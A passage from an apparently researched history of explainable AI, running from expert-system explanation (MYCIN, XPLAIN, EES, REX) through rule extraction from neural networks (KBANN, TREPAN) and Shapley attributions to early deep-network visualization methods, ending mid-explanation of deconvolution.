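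Moore and Paris illustrate this with an adviser system that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. Its goal is for the user to replace the command SETQ with SETF, so it plans to recommend the change and then persuade the user by giving a motive. User and system share the goal of making the program easier to maintain, so the system contrasts the two commands on a point that matters for maintenance. SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF works for any "generalized variable". The system's record of what this user knows does not include that term, so the system adds a definition to its plan.

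The system in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) keeps the plan behind its explanation, including its assumptions about the user and the alternatives it could have chosen, and uses it to interpret what the user says next. If the user asks only "why?" after the advice about SETF, the question might be about the command or about maintenance. The plan includes the purpose of each sentence, which narrows down what the user could mean. If the user hasn't understood, the system can try a strategy it passed over the first time or explain a term it wrongly assumed the user knew.

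The EES group used the framework to build systems in other fields, including fault diagnosis for a space station and local computer networks, and treatment advice in a cardiac intensive care unit. Many of the explanation strategies carried over. Moore and Paris call this experience promising but leave many questions open, including how a system should decide which earlier remarks it can discard.

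EES's designers insisted that its explanations be faithful, a requirement they called fidelity. The program had to generate its text directly from the knowledge it used to solve problems. It could choose which parts of its reasoning to tell a particular user, and in what order, but it could not invent different reasoning to explain the answer.

### REX and the separate account

Michael Wick and William Thompson relaxed that requirement in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). Like Gilbert, they thought traces suited engineers better than users. Clancey (2019) recalled that the MYCIN group used the program's explanations every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis. For users, Wick and Thompson proposed treating explanation as a separate problem. Their program, REX, takes the expert system's conclusion and uses further knowledge of the subject to build an account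 that leads from the data to that conclusion.

In the MYCIN consultation, the questions covered surgery, crowding and alcohol before reaching the patient's burns, which point to Pseudomonas. A reconstructed explanation could start with the burns, give the reason burned skin is vulnerable to Pseudomonas, and leave out the earlier questions.

The drawback is that the clearer story may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. If the expert system reached a correct conclusion by a faulty rule, REX may present a sound argument for the conclusion and leave the faulty rule hidden. A doctor who wants to know whether the conclusion is defensible may not mind. But the explanation would mislead an engineer looking for the fault, or a doctor who took it as evidence that the program reasons well in general. Later researchers would call this a post-hoc explanation, although the expert system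 could have given a faithful one.

In REX's defence, human experts do much the same. The physicians who struggled to justify their own rules were evidently constructing reasons after the fact, and patients and colleagues accept such reasons all the time. Swartout had noticed a related habit in teachers, who tell "white lies", simple versions of a theory that are wrong but close enough to help a student towards the right one. He thought XPLAIN could usefully do the same by first explaining an older, simpler version of a program. But he also wanted it to go on to show how the program really worked, which a reconstructed account does not necessarily do.

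Wick and Thompson's approach is also difficult in practice because the explainer has to be able to solve the original problem itself, as Fennel and Johannes point out in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*. A developer would then have to build the expertise twice. Fennel and Johannes made a more modest proposal, to provide links that would take a user from a rule to text and graphics about the deeper knowledge behind it.

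### Testing explanations on users

Most of these arguments rested on examples and on the designers' judgement of what users needed. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested explanations on twenty practising auditors, who evaluated the output of an expert system in a laboratory. Auditors were suitable because their decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check afterwards. The experiment compared three types of explanation drawn from a theoretical model of argument. A trace reported the steps, a justification gave the reasons behind them, and a strategy explanation described the overall approach. Ye and Johnson measured how much the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions.

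Ye and Johnson found that explanations made the advice more acceptable, and that justification was the most effective type. This agrees with what Clancey and Swartout had argued for a decade, and it is better evidence than the 1981 survey of physicians, who only imagined a program that explained itself. Ye and Johnson note that there had previously been little empirical evidence that explanations influenced users' confidence. However, their sample was small, with twenty people from a single profession.

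A dissertation experiment, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, supports the same conclusion. Participants' opinions of the system depended heavily on whether it offered justifications. This even affected their ratings of how easy the system was to use, although justifications did not affect actual ease of use. The experiment also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones the user had to request, and found that having to press a single key may be enough to deter people from looking at an explanation.

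The finding about ease of use is a reason for caution with both studies, because it suggests that a good justification creates a favourable impression that spreads to unrelated judgements. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of success, since users should become less willing to accept bad advice after reading the reasons for it. Ye and Johnson expected their result to hold in other fields where nobody can readily verify a decision. In those fields, a persuasive justification for a wrong answer would do the most harm, and an experiment on acceptance can't distinguish it from a good justification.

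### The user's part in an explanation

By the mid-1990s, researchers in this field had largely stopped treating explanation as printing what the program did. They saw it partly as a problem of knowledge, because a program can't give reasons that nobody has put into it, and partly as a problem of communicating with a particular person.

Clancey took the second idea furthest, in a critical look back at his own work. He wrote that the MYCIN group had pictured knowledge as something engineers transferred from experts to users and students who lacked it, with explanation as a way of delivering it. He had come to see explanation as a negotiation in which both sides contribute, and mentioned a study of radio phone-in programmes in which callers helped to define the problem and judged how useful the expert's advice was. If he had thought this way in 1975, he wrote, he would have given MYCIN to medical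 students before building GUIDON and challenged them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

Commercial practice changed more slowly. Around 1990, almost all commercial expert-system shells, the ready-made frameworks to which a company added its own rules, still offered explanations like MYCIN's. A trace took a developer very little work, whereas explanations like those of XPLAIN and EES required someone to write down the causes, the principles and a description of the user.

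## 1988 to 2010: expert systems decline and learned models need explaining

Swartout, Moore and Paris were still improving the explanations that expert systems gave when the market for those systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s boom. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups, and development groups inside large companies found that the AI label no longer brought them money or respect, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Universities changed more slowly. Few established professors seem to have left the field, but research grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs.

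### Why rules became a burden

To build an expert system, an engineer had to draw the rules out of a specialist and write them in a form the program could use. This typically took months of intensive effort, according to Bloomfield in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*. Clancey's experience with physicians suggests that it took so long partly because experts who can't readily say why they follow a rule probably can't list all the rules they follow either. Schwalbe and Finzel blame the difficulty of capturing this implicit knowledge for expert systems' loss of popularity.

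Once an expert system was built, someone had to maintain its rules. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, writes that builders gave maintenance little thought because they expected a long initial analysis to produce a complete model. When many rules interact, it is hard to predict all the effects of changing one. In MYCIN, for example, a programmer could have changed the questions the system asked just by reordering the conditions of RULE535.

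Towell and Shavlik point out in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* that hand-built systems also assume their rules are complete and correct, which is extremely difficult to achieve for most real tasks. The systems were therefore brittle, failing abruptly on cases their builders had not foreseen. MYCIN could not suggest an organism that no rule mentioned, however clear the evidence. Adding rules filled some gaps, but thousands of interacting rules could make a program intolerably slow.

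People still disagree about whether expert systems failed or were absorbed into ordinary software. In the 1990s, companies kept automating decisions with encoded rules but called it business logic, and rules were also central to the new field of network security. Both views can be right, because the technique survived but the label "expert system" stopped attracting the money that research on explaining such systems depended on.

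Some researchers tried to repair the method. Ripple Down Rules, which Richards reviews, is designed for rules that will sometimes be wrong. When an expert sees a wrong conclusion, she adds an exception to the rule that produced it and leaves the other rules alone. Other researchers had the computer write the rules. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes programs that work out rules to reproduce an expert's decisions on sample cases. The result is often a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. Bloomfield studied Expert-Ease, a commercial product of this kind, and proposed criteria for choosing subjects that suited it.

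Rule induction shows that learning from data did not by itself make AI systems opaque, though the common account treats the two changes as one. A small decision tree learned from data is still readable, although nobody wrote it by hand. But learning from data left MYCIN's other problem unsolved. A tree learned from prescriptions might correctly include the rule that young children do not get tetracycline without the reason for it, which is the drug's effect on their teeth.

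### The turn to probability and data

AI researchers were also changing how they handled uncertainty. MYCIN combined certainty factors that its developers had assigned by judgement. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which put reasoning under uncertainty on a proper statistical basis. Within a few years leading researchers had adopted the approach. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, emphasized probability and had one chapter out of 27 on neural networks.

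Starting in the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek worked on speech recognition using statistical models that estimate which word is likely to follow another. The group trained them on a huge amount of text, much of it legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences. The numbers in these models do not correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, so the systems could not produce explanations of their output.

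Researchers in a large part of AI had given up readable rules for better results two decades before the 2012 ImageNet contest, which complicates the claim that deep learning ended the first era. They had done so without neural networks, which were marginal until the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Where explanation research went

Pearl's own models were easier to explain. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, in which arrows mark direct dependence and each variable has a table of probabilities. Pearl imagined experts defining the relationships, so a program could justify a conclusion by showing the chain of links that connected it to the evidence.

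A program can also report what the numbers mean. Suppose a disease has a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a symptom is six times as common in people who have the disease as in people who don't. Finding the symptom multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, which raises the probability to 40%. A program can present the factor of six as the strength of that evidence. This partly answers Davis's doubt that replaying Bayesian arithmetic would explain anything, although this kind of explanation gets much harder when many findings depend on one another.

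Other researchers studied explanations in recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Confalonieri and colleagues list several purposes for these explanations, including persuading the user, helping the user decide quickly or well, showing how the system works, and letting the user tell the system it is wrong. These aims can conflict. A shop may want explanations that persuade customers to buy, while a customer may be better off with one that reveals a poor match. Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors had the same difficulty because it measured acceptance.

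Work on explanation also continued in teaching and military training. Debrief, a system W. Lewis Johnson described in 1994, explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots. It stored a pilot's state during the mission, including what the pilot had observed and believed. Afterwards it could recall that state, change parts of it, and check whether the pilot would have decided differently. It used the parts that changed the decision as the explanation. The simulated pilot was a symbolic program, but later researchers also varied the input and observed the output to explain learned models.

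### The first system called XAI

The abbreviation XAI comes from this military work. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army captains to lead an infantry company in city fighting. The player commands about 120 soldiers by giving orders to platoons, and the program breaks each order into smaller tasks. For "Clear building", it assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and the remaining squads to assault the building, then divides the assault into tasks for each floor and each room. A player who sees only the soldiers' movements may not recognise that they are carrying out his order, and may blame the AI when the mission fails.

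During a mission, which took between half an hour and two hours, the program logged thousands of events, including every task and the unit that received it. Afterwards the player could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose a question about the soldier's platoon from a menu. If he asked about its mission, the program used a sentence template to reply that the 2nd platoon was clearing a building, in two steps. He could also ask how the task was progressing, how the platoon was organised, and how many soldiers and how much ammunition it had left.

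This is close to MYCIN's method, and van Lent and colleagues name MYCIN, Debrief and the Explainable Expert Systems project as their motivation. Their system had the same limitation. It could not tell a player why he had to secure the perimeter before the assault, because the people who wrote the tasks had specified the order but not the reason. Van Lent and colleagues preferred to solve this by having an automatic planner derive the tactics from written principles, much as Swartout's XPLAIN had derived a dosing program 21 years earlier.

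Early versions also explained what individual squads were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep captains focused on platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. Davis had resisted the temptation to do the same in MYCIN. An Army evaluation of the game in 2003 reported nothing specific about the explanations, so there is no evidence that they helped anyone learn. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes a later version of the system that extended the question answering and began to add an automated tutor.

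The term "explainable AI", which people now associate with opaque neural networks, began as the name of a program that reported hand-written knowledge. The program's developers saw themselves as continuing the work of the 1970s and 1980s.

### A network that produces rules on request

Other researchers had been working on explanations for neural networks since the 1980s. Stephen Gallant's *Connectionist expert systems* (1988) replaced the rule base with a network ("connectionist" means based on neural networks). His program, MACIE, learned the network's weights from example cases. To a user it looked much like MYCIN, because it asked questions and could support a conclusion with an if-then rule.

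In MACIE, an input is +1 if a fact is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is unknown. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 if the total is positive. For example, a unit for a disease might have weights of 4 for fever, 2 for rash and 1 for cough. If the patient has a fever and the other two facts are unknown, the total is 4. Rash and cough can lower it by at most 3, so the program can conclude that the disease is present without asking about them.

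MACIE generated its explanation in a similar way. It started with the most heavily weighted known input that favoured the conclusion, then added other such inputs until together they outweighed everything else. Here the fever alone is enough, so the rule is "if fever, then disease". Nobody wrote that rule, and the network did not store it, but it describes the unit's output correctly for every patient because no combination of rash and cough can reverse the result. MACIE could give a dependable rule for a learned unit, but it could not explain why fever should indicate the disease.

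### Rules in, training, rules out

Towell and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, used a neural network to correct rules that an expert had written. Their method, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), has three stages, the last of which returns the corrected knowledge as rules.

KBANN converts rules into a network by turning their facts into input units, their intermediate conclusions into hidden units (the units between input and output), and their final conclusions into output units. Strong connections link each conclusion to its conditions. A unit becomes active when its weighted input exceeds a threshold called the bias. For a rule with three conditions, weights of 4 and a bias of 10 would work. If all three conditions hold, the input is 12, which is 2 above the bias, and the usual S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives an output of 0.88. If one condition fails, the input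 is 8 and the output is 0.12. At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules.

KBANN then adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but the rules leave out, along with connections with near-zero weights. Training on examples can strengthen these connections or weaken the original ones, so the network can learn conditions that the expert forgot.

Extracting rules from the trained network is the hardest stage. Towell and Shavlik compared a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery without revealing it. The existing approach was to search, for each unit, for every combination of inputs that was sure to activate it. The number of combinations doubles with each additional input, so researchers had to cut the search short. Even then, it produced about 300 rules for each of Towell and Shavlik's real problems.

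They noticed that many of those rules were variations on one another. Suppose that B, C and D have equal positive weights, that E has a negative weight of the same size, and that A becomes active if any three of the four inputs are favourable. The search returns four separate rules, and all of them amount to one:

If 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A.

A rule of this form is called an m-of-n rule. Their extraction method, which they describe in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993), looks for such rules directly:

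1. Group the connections into each unit by similar weight.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Drop groups that have no effect on whether the unit becomes active.
4. Retrain the biases to make up for these changes, keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write one rule for each unit, and simplify it where possible.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The extracted rules closely matched the accuracy of the networks they came from, and were better than the rules produced by programs that corrected the expert's rules without using a network.

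Unlike most networks, KBANN started with hidden units that represented an expert's named concepts. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training did not change what the units meant. This usually seemed to be true when they inspected trained networks, so they could put the original names on the extracted rules. A network that starts from random weights has no such names. It often uses distributed representations, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, so a separate rule for each unit may mean very little.

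### Opening the network or only querying it

By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to need a classification, and the field adopted the one in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Its best-known distinction is based on how much of the network a method uses. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's individual units, as KBANN does. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

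Their other criteria included the form of the rules, the computing time, and whether a method works only on specially designed networks. According to *Understanding the data*, for example, RULEX needs a network in which each hidden unit responds to one region of the data, so that each unit can be turned into a rule. They also judged the rules by accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility, and consistency when the network is retrained.

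Their references include a 1977 paper on MYCIN's production rules, Gilbert's review of explanation, and Moore and Swartout's work on follow-up questions. These researchers, at least, knew the literature on explaining expert systems when they wrote about explaining networks. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, another early survey, already calls networks "black boxes" and describes attempts to extract rules like those of an expert system.

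Each approach has a drawback. Decompositional methods can in principle describe what happens inside the network, but most assume that a unit is either fully on or fully off, and their rules become inaccurate when units take values in between. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun (1995) avoided this assumption by computing the range of values each unit could take, which let him prove that a proposed rule agreed with the network. However, he had no good way to find short rules to propose. Pedagogical methods work on almost any model, but they can only establish that the rules and the network give the same answers.

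### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, the best-documented pedagogical method of the period. TREPAN builds a surrogate model, a decision tree that imitates the network. An ordinary tree-learning program has a fixed set of examples and runs short of them near the bottom of the tree, where each branch covers only a few. TREPAN can generate as many new examples as it needs and use the network to label them.

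The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their true labels with the network's answers. Begin with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where more detail would help most. The score for a leaf is the share of all cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A leaf that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.
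3. Make up new cases that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 to work with. TREPAN draws a random value for each feature, following the way that feature is distributed in the training data, and the network labels the result.
4. Find the single test that best separates the classes. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, which turns it into an m-of-n test such as "at least 2 of: chest pain, high blood pressure, age over 60".
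5. Split the leaf with this test. If almost all the cases in a new branch belong to one class according to the network, leave that branch as a leaf.
6. Stop when the tree has 15 tests or no leaf needs splitting.

The limit of 15 keeps the tree readable for more people, though a larger tree could follow the network more closely.

Fidelity, which is how often the tree agrees with the network, is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how often the tree is right. Suppose that a network is right on 90 of 100 test cases, its tree is right on 86, and the two agree on 92. The tree's accuracy is 86% and its fidelity is 92%. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever the network and tree disagree, so the network must be right on 6 of the 8 disagreements and the tree on 2. Both are wrong on another 8 cases. The tree's fidelity rises when it copies those 8 mistakes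 and falls when it corrects the network on the other 2 cases. That is appropriate if the purpose is to find out what the network does, including its errors.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, two about DNA, one about heart disease and one about the voting records of members of the US Congress. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the training examples.

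| Data set | Examples | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant for the promoters. They were also smaller, with an average of 10 tests for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 in C4.5's trees. Someone who wanted a readable tree was therefore better off training an opaque network first and extracting the tree from it.

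The trees varied more in how well they described the networks. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on one case in seven. By the same arithmetic as above, the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of cases, which is more than half of the network's errors. This tree is a decent classifier, but it would mislead anyone who used it to learn where the network goes wrong. An average fidelity of 94% can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the remaining 6% includes the unusual patients a doctor most needs to ask about.

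Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature of its invented cases separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to describe how the network behaves on those combinations. Craven and Shavlik measured how comprehensible the trees were by counting tests and symbols, without asking anyone to use them.

TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to opaque models other than neural networks. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* applied it to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the extracted tree was as accurate as the network. Research on rule extraction continued through the years that Mueller and colleagues call a winter. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) reported very high fidelity, and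 the method in *Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2007) could reach any fidelity a user asked for. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a systematic review by Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), shows that the work has continued since.

### Explaining one prediction

A tree for the whole model may be more than a user wants. A patient, for example, usually wants to know about their own prediction. Two papers in 2010 offered explanations of individual predictions for classifiers in general. Both produce feature attributions, which are scores for the parts of an input.

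In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier's answer by finding which small changes to the input would change it most. Their explanation is the list of slopes ∂p/∂x₁, ∂p/∂x₂ and so on, calculated at that input, where p(x) is the probability that input x belongs to some class other than the predicted one. A large positive slope means that raising that feature would quickly make the predicted class less likely. For classifiers that give an answer without a probability, they fitted a smooth probability model to the classifier's answers and used that model's slopes, so they were explaining a surrogate. They applied the method to handwritten digits and to chemical compounds that may cause mutations. For the compounds, the features with large slopes included chemical groups that toxicologists already knew to be harmful.

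A slope describes the effect of a small change, which may be very different from how much a feature contributed. Suppose an alarm sounds if it detects smoke or heat, and it has detected both. Removing either one leaves the alarm on, so a method that changes one feature at a time gives both a score of zero, even though they set off the alarm.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this problem by revealing the input's values one at a time and measuring how much each changed the expected prediction. A feature's score is its average effect over every order in which the values could be revealed. This is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Suppose smoke and heat are each present half the time, independently, and either sets off the alarm. The alarm then sounds in 75%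 of cases. When both are present, learning about the smoke first raises the expected prediction from 75% to 100%, and learning about the heat afterwards adds nothing. In the other order, the whole increase is attributed to heat. Each feature therefore scores 12.5 percentage points, and the two scores add up to the 25-point increase. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets to consider, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the scores from a random sample of orders.

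By 2010, researchers could explain a trained model with a global surrogate or with scores for a single prediction, and neither method required access to the model's internal workings. Deep learning caused neither the decline of expert systems nor the invention of post-hoc explanation.

The remaining argument for the common account concerns scale and inputs. Craven and Shavlik's networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units, whereas the 2012 ImageNet winner had 60 million parameters. Their heart-disease tree was readable largely because each patient had already been described by 13 meaningful measurements. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a short tree whose first test is "at least 3 of these 8 pixels are dark".

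## 2006 to 2015: deep networks and the first methods for looking inside them

Between 2006 and 2012, neural networks that learned directly from images and sound went from a minority interest to a serious rival of the best existing methods, which they clearly outperformed in image recognition. In 2009, three years before the ImageNet result, researchers started building tools for looking inside these networks.

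### How deep learning arrived

Networks with many layers had disappointed researchers in the 1980s because they were very hard to train. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found a way round this, known as layer-wise pretraining. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, describe a version that works like this:

1. Take unlabelled images, damage each one (for example by blanking some pixels at random), and train the first layer to restore the original.
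2. Fix that layer's weights, treat its outputs as new data, and train a second layer on them in the same way.
3. Add as many layers as required, then train the whole stack on labelled examples as usual.

The first two steps give the network a good set of starting weights, from which ordinary training more easily finds a good solution.

Speech recognition came next. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft to transcribe speech with neural networks. Within months, according to Communications of the ACM, he and two graduate students matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of his students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Speech recognition had relied on statistical models since Jelinek's work at IBM, so the switch to neural networks replaced few readable rules.

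The 2012 ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses for each test photograph. Hinton's group missed the correct label on 15.3% of the test photographs, and the runner-up on 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue. The usual figure of 60 million parameters is for just one of these networks. A single network got 18.2% wrong, which would still have won easily. The group did not use unsupervised pretraining. Looking back, Krizhevsky and colleagues think earlier deep networks had mainly lacked labelled data and computing power, so the 2006 pretraining method revived interest in deep networks but was not essential to them.

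The runner-up had used statistical summaries of hand-designed image features. Berkouk and colleagues quote an interview in which a computer vision researcher later told Cardon and his co-authors that Hinton's black box had wrecked ten years of tuning and sophistication. Most of the field switched to deep networks over the next year or two, and by 2015 better versions had cut the error rate by another factor of three.

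A break "around 2010" therefore falls in the middle of a process that took about a decade. By 2010 researchers had a training method, a promising result in speech and a first technique for inspecting what a deep network had learned. But the best entry in that year's ImageNet contest still averaged six models built on different features, with an error rate of 28.2%. One could reasonably date the turning point to 2009 in speech research and 2012 in vision.

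### Why a trace had nothing to report

A computer can log everything it calculates, so it could produce a MYCIN-style trace for the 2012 network. The network's first layer has 290,400 units, each of which multiplies 363 numbers from a small patch of the photograph by learned weights. For one photograph, the trace would include about 105 million multiplications from the first layer alone, and seven more layers follow.

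The main difficulty, more than length, is that no author had written down the network's knowledge, so there was nothing to quote. When a doctor typed HOW, MYCIN went down its history tree until it reached something the doctor had told it. The same procedure in the network ends at the brightness of a pixel. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN went up the tree to a rule that an expert had written for a purpose. In the network, that procedure would reach a weight of, say, 0.013, and the only available reason for that number is that it helped reduce errors on the training photographs.

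People had still put some knowledge into the network. It was convolutional: each unit in the early layers takes input from one small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. This design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these assumptions "mostly correct". The design only approaches the ideal behind such networks, which Berkouk and colleagues describe as learning without a theory of the world. But the assumptions apply to photographs in general, so they can't explain why a particular photograph shows a giraffe.

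A model can be readable even if no person wrote it, as small learned decision trees show. The lack of an author explains why rule tracing failed, but researchers in the 1990s had already turned to extracting rules from neural networks instead.

### Why extracted rules did not help much

The first obstacle to rule extraction was the inputs. The 2012 network takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader, and it would stop working if the photographer had aimed slightly to the left. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on up to 2,048 shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, because the copies still show the same thing even though its parts, such as a giraffe's neck, fall on different pixels. Sound has the same problem, since a word spoken a tenth of a second later occupies different samples in the recording.

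This was not new in 2012. Bell Labs had trained networks to read handwritten digits from images since the 1980s, and its technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. Rule extraction worked well in the 1990s partly because researchers such as Craven and Shavlik tested it on data in which every input had a name.

Distributed representations made rules about individual units deeper in the network hard to interpret. Suppose a layer has ten units, each either on or off. If every unit stands for one concept, the layer can represent ten concepts, and a rule about unit 4 has a clear meaning. If concepts correspond to patterns across all ten units, the layer has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns available, but unit 4 is on in about half of them, so a rule about it alone has little meaning. The 2012 network showed signs of storing information in this way.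 When Krizhevsky and colleagues compared photographs using all 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer, photographs of dogs were close to each other, as were photographs of elephants, even when the poses and pixels were very different. This obstacle was also familiar, since Thrun had already been trying to extract rules from distributed representations in 1995.

Finally, the rule sets would have been enormous. Some units in the 2012 network have 4,096 inputs, so a full search would have to consider a number of combinations that is 1,234 digits long. Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n rules avoid listing the combinations, and because convolutional units share weights, one rule could cover each set of matching units. Based on the published layer sizes, that would still leave more than 10,000 rules, many with thousands of conditions, when Towell and Shavlik had complained about 300 rules. This estimate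 does not rule out a clever method that finds a shorter description. TREPAN, for example, kept its trees short whatever the size of the network, but the trees were somewhat less faithful to the network as a result.

The meaningless inputs seem the hardest of these obstacles to get around. A researcher can accept lower fidelity to get a shorter tree, or ignore the hidden units by treating the network as a black box, but neither choice helps if the tree's tests refer to single pixels. If so, the older methods failed much more for photographs and recordings than for tables of named measurements. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) advise against choosing deep learning by default and prefer a decision tree wherever it solves the problem satisfactorily.

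### Pictures of what a unit responds to

The new methods produced images instead of rules. They took advantage of the fact that most people can interpret a picture made of 50,000 pixels at a glance, even though a single pixel is meaningless by itself.

Erhan and colleagues introduced one of these methods, activation maximisation, in 2009. It looks for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly:

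x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is an image, h is the unit's activation, and θ is the network's fixed weights and offsets. The condition holds the image's norm, ‖x‖, at ρ, because otherwise the method could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

For a unit in the first layer, the best image of a given size is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. If an image has two pixels and the unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, the best image of size 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. There is no such formula for deeper units, so the method searches for an image, starting with random pixels. At each step, it calculates how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and rescales the image. It repeats these steps until the activation stops growing much. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust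 the weights, but here only the image changes.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. They expected different random starting images to lead to different results, because a deep unit's response is a complicated function of the input, but most of nine starts gave roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units trained on digits responded most strongly to shapes that looked like parts of digits or "pseudo-digits", and some of those trained on scenes responded most strongly to corners. Each pattern activated mainly the unit it came from. This was encouraging evidence that single units could have a recognizable meaning even when representations are distributed.

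With slightly larger images, patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one pattern. Erhan and colleagues doubted whether a deep unit trained on large images would have a simple description. They also had no objective way to decide which of their visualisation methods was best and judged the results by eye.

A simpler alternative is to look through a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most. Then someone has to guess what the photographs have in common. If they all show dogs on lawns, the unit might respond to dogs or to grass. *Feature Visualization*, an article on the site Distill, recommends synthesising an image because it separates what causes the response from what merely occurs alongside it. (The article is *Feature Visualization* in the sense of a method as well as a title, since the field later adopted that name for the whole approach.)

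Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to a network trained on ImageNet. They searched for an image I that would give a high value to

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the network's score for one category, such as "goose", and λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. They used the raw score because the final probability can also rise when the scores of other categories fall, and an image that looks unlike anything else is not necessarily a good goose. The resulting images typically showed several aspects of a category at once.

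Researchers then tried to make such images easier to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added new penalties, known as regularisation, and produced clearer pictures. But the penalties reflect what people expect pictures to look like, so a clearer picture may be a less complete account of what activates the unit. Davis had faced a similar choice between accuracy and ease of understanding when he wrote MYCIN's explanations.

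### Running the network backwards

Activation maximisation produces one ideal image for a unit. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead used deconvolution to find which part of a real photograph had activated the unit. This method sends the activation back through the layers towards the pixels.

A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to its input. Each filter is a small grid of weights, and its responses at every position form a feature map. The layer then rectifies the map, which means replacing negative values with zero. Many layers also pool it, keeping only the largest value in each small region. Deconvolution selects one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and reverses these operations in turn:

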